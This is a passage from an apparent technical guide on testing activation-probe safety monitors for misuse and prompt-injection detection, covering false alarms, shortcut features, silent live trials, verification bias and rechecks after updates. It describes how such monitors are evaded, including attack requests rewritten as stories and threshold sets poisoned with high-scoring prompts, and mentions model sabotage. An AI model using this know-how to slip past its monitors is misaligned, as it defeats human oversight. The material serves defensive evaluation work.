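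Thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7% (14 of 75) for the main activation probe and 20% for the combined monitor. The text-only monitor also reached 20%, so the activations weren't the cause. If the tasks used to set the threshold and the test tasks came from the same population, 14 or more false alarms in 75 tasks would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The two sets evidently differed, although both came from the same simulation.

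For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, too few even for a 10% limit on false positives. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading.

In Gao's classification, the results for the high-stakes and refusal monitors support the claim that activations add something to the text-only method. The results for the two agent monitors support only the claim that the information can be read from the activations. None of the four monitors qualifies as a working alarm.

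Gao also found that choosing a probe by AUROC can produce a worse alarm. Training the refusal probe to do well at low false positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection, so the result shows only that AUROC and alarm performance can rank probes differently.

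The study is small. Both agent tests used one model with 7 billion parameters, and the AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack. That test had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao had planned, although catching none of them still makes a detection rate above about 9% unlikely. A larger model may represent the relevant information better, and a large company can easily collect 59 harmless tasks. We can't infer from four chosen examples how often activation monitors fail in deployment.

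### Ruling out shortcuts before launch

High test scores can have several explanations, so the company in our example needs several tests. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, so that the company spends little effort on a probe that fails early.

| Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | simple features such as wording or length are enough to pass the test |
| Unseen datasets | the probe recognises the sources of its training data |
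| Hard negatives | the probe reacts to alarming words or to cybersecurity in general |
| Matched pairs | the probe reacts to something else that differs between harmful and harmless requests |
| Steering | the probe uses a by-product that doesn't affect the model's behaviour |
| Silent running | the test data doesn't resemble live traffic |
| Recheck after updates | the results apply only to the old model |

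A baseline can be very simple. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes that detect when an agent in AgentDojo has just read planted instructions. The probes had an AUROC of 0.97–1.00 on the usual test. A classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation's length and the current position in it had an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

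The company should repeat the comparison between probes and text classifiers on every dataset, because the result can change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on XSTest had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93 on kinds of prompt missing from their training data, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, a dataset from other authors, the probes reached 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so for one of the four models the probe led by only 0.03.

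Testing on new datasets also shows whether the threshold still works. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench. For the cyber probe, the company could hold out entire types of attack, such as all requests about phishing, as well as some programming languages and very long tasks. It should set the threshold before looking at the results.

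Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, test whether the probe merely detects the subject. At their default threshold, the probes in that study flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of everyday instructions. The company can choose hard negatives like those for the Gemini monitor, and should report the error rate on them separately.

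Even good hard negatives may differ from attacks in length, tone or source, so the company also needs matched pairs of requests in which only the target property changes. In one request, a user might ask how a worm spreads "so that I can block it", and in the other, "so that I can improve it". The pairs must include many different wordings, or the probe could pass by learning the word "improve".

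Kale and Vishwanath used such pairs to compare each attack with the same point in a run without the planted text, and with a version containing a harmless notice in the attack's format. The table gives the median share, across six models, of cases flagged at the default threshold.

| Case | Usual training data | With matched harmless cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no planted text | 80% | 17% |
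| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The probes had evidently learned a lot about when attacks occur and what they look like. Adding matched cases to the training data removed most of these false alarms, but the company should then repeat the earlier tests. In applications missing from the training data, the improved probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the original probes caught 95%.

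Scores also vary when nothing important has changed, so the company needs to measure this ordinary variation. *CG-Probes* (2026), which tests probes on patients' health queries, measures it with paraphrases. For two of the properties it targets, changing only that property moved the score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as a paraphrase did. The company can test for unwanted effects in the same way, by changing the user's tone or the model's persona while keeping the request fixed.

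The company needs to run steering experiments only if it wants to claim that the model itself recognises an attack. In that case, it should steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether the model responds to harmless programming questions with refusals or warnings more often than when steered by the same amount in random directions.

### Silent running on live traffic

A monitor that passes these tests can run on live traffic without taking any action. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial, although its monitor checks an agent's output and doesn't use activations. On the first day, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, before it could affect anyone, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

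Those 26 quiet days provide no evidence about misses. To estimate misses, someone has to read cases that did not set off the alarm. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a live detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and machines. Analysts read only the flagged cases, so they could calculate that 81% of the alarms were correct, close to the 84% in testing, but not the share of intruders the detector caught.

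If a monitor catches 43 of 100 attacks and reviewers read only what it flags, they will find those 43 and not the 57 it missed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer, after which only men with high results have a biopsy, so doctors know little about cancer in men with low results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive cases makes a test appear to miss fewer cases than it does.

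Reading a random sample of unflagged tasks won't help much when harm is rare. Suppose the other 57 attacks are among 990,000 unflagged tasks. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 94% of the time. Reviewers do better by reading more of the tasks that scored just below the threshold, or that another method such as a text classifier has flagged. They can then correct for the uneven sampling. If task $i$ had a probability $s_i$ of being in the sample, the estimated number of misses is

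$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{harmful tasks found}} \frac{1}{s_i}$$

If reviewers read one in 20 of the tasks just below the threshold and find two attacks, they would estimate 40 attacks in that group. But because they found only two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 144. The simulation study on verification bias likewise found that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. The company should therefore also have testers send known attacks through the live system and count how many set off the alarm.

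### Rechecks after updates

Updating the model can shift the monitor's scores, so the company should keep a set of harmless prompts and rerun them after every update. In Shire and Kim's tests, a rule based on AUROC detected just 2% of the cases in which an update had doubled or halved the false positive rate. A check based on the average and spread of the new scores on the stored prompts detected 92% of those cases and correctly passed 90% of the others.

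The company also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. If the monitor may flag at most 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of such a set with high-scoring harmful prompts, and the new threshold was so high that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Because resetting the threshold may not restore lost detection, the company should rerun its labelled attacks and matched pairs too.

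### Unreliable labels, privacy and cost

Labelling mistakes can have the same effect as tampering. If 2% of the tasks labelled harmless are attacks, and these score highest, a threshold that flags 1% of the set will fall among the attacks' scores. The company should therefore have two experts independently relabel the highest-scoring tasks in the set, mixed with lower-scoring ones and without the scores, so that the scores can't influence them.

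Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful distort the results too. If a tenth of the supposed attacks are harmless, a perfect monitor appears to miss 10% of attacks. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the apparent misses on their cyber data, even though experts had labelled the original prompts. Where experts often disagree, the company has to make its rules more precise or accept that no monitor can match the labels closely.

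To review unflagged tasks, staff must read the work of people who have given no cause for suspicion. The company can limit this intrusion by taking small samples, removing personal details first, and restricting access. Gao also recommends keeping logs for as short a time as possible. But removing personal details could remove a target's name, which may be the detail that distinguishes a test of one's own server from an attack on someone else's. Short retention also makes rechecks harder, so the company may need volunteers who agree to let it store their tasks.

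Stored activations need as much protection as text, since researchers have recovered details such as a user's occupation from them.

Labelling and review take most of the effort, but better training data can save enough computation to justify the work of producing it. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's original probes sent a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check, while their improved probes sent 74,000. At one second per check, the improved probes reduce computation from about 88 hours to 21.

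### How much proof each use needs

All this testing may be excessive for a monitor used only as a low-compute first filter. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a first stage can flag far more traffic when a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Gao notes that such a filter can be useful in a cascade without outperforming a text-only monitor, because it adds almost no computation.

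This argument is right about false alarms, which the second stage can correct, but it doesn't apply to misses, because the second stage never receives them. If the filter catches a share $d_1$ of attacks and the second stage catches a share $d_2$ of those it receives, the cascade catches

$$d = d_1 d_2 \le d_1$$

With $d_1 = 0.8$ and $d_2 = 0.95$, the cascade catches 76%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 80%.

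Attackers can also learn to avoid the filter. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as parts of a story, their selected probe missed 42% of them, up from 9%. The company should therefore measure the filter's misses on disguised attacks as carefully as it would for a monitor that blocks.

A filter needs more evidence if its score also affects the final decision, as it does in Anthropic's cascade.

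| Use of the monitor | Evidence needed about false alarms | Evidence needed about misses |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm suggests what staff should read | how many reviews are wasted | little, if other safeguards are in place |
| An alarm sends a task to a second monitor | the share of traffic it escalates | detection at the actual threshold, including disguised attacks |
| An alarm stops a task | a certified rate per task, also for groups such as security testers | the same |
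| An alarm counts as evidence against a user | evidence from outside the monitor in each case | little |
| Silence counts as evidence that a model is safe | little | detection of the specific misconduct, in realistic conditions |

The last two uses need the most care, because no second stage corrects the monitor's errors. When harm is rare, most alarms may be false, so the company should not suspend an account because of an alarm alone. And if a monitor has never detected a real case of sabotage by a model, a month without alarms is weak evidence that no sabotage took place.
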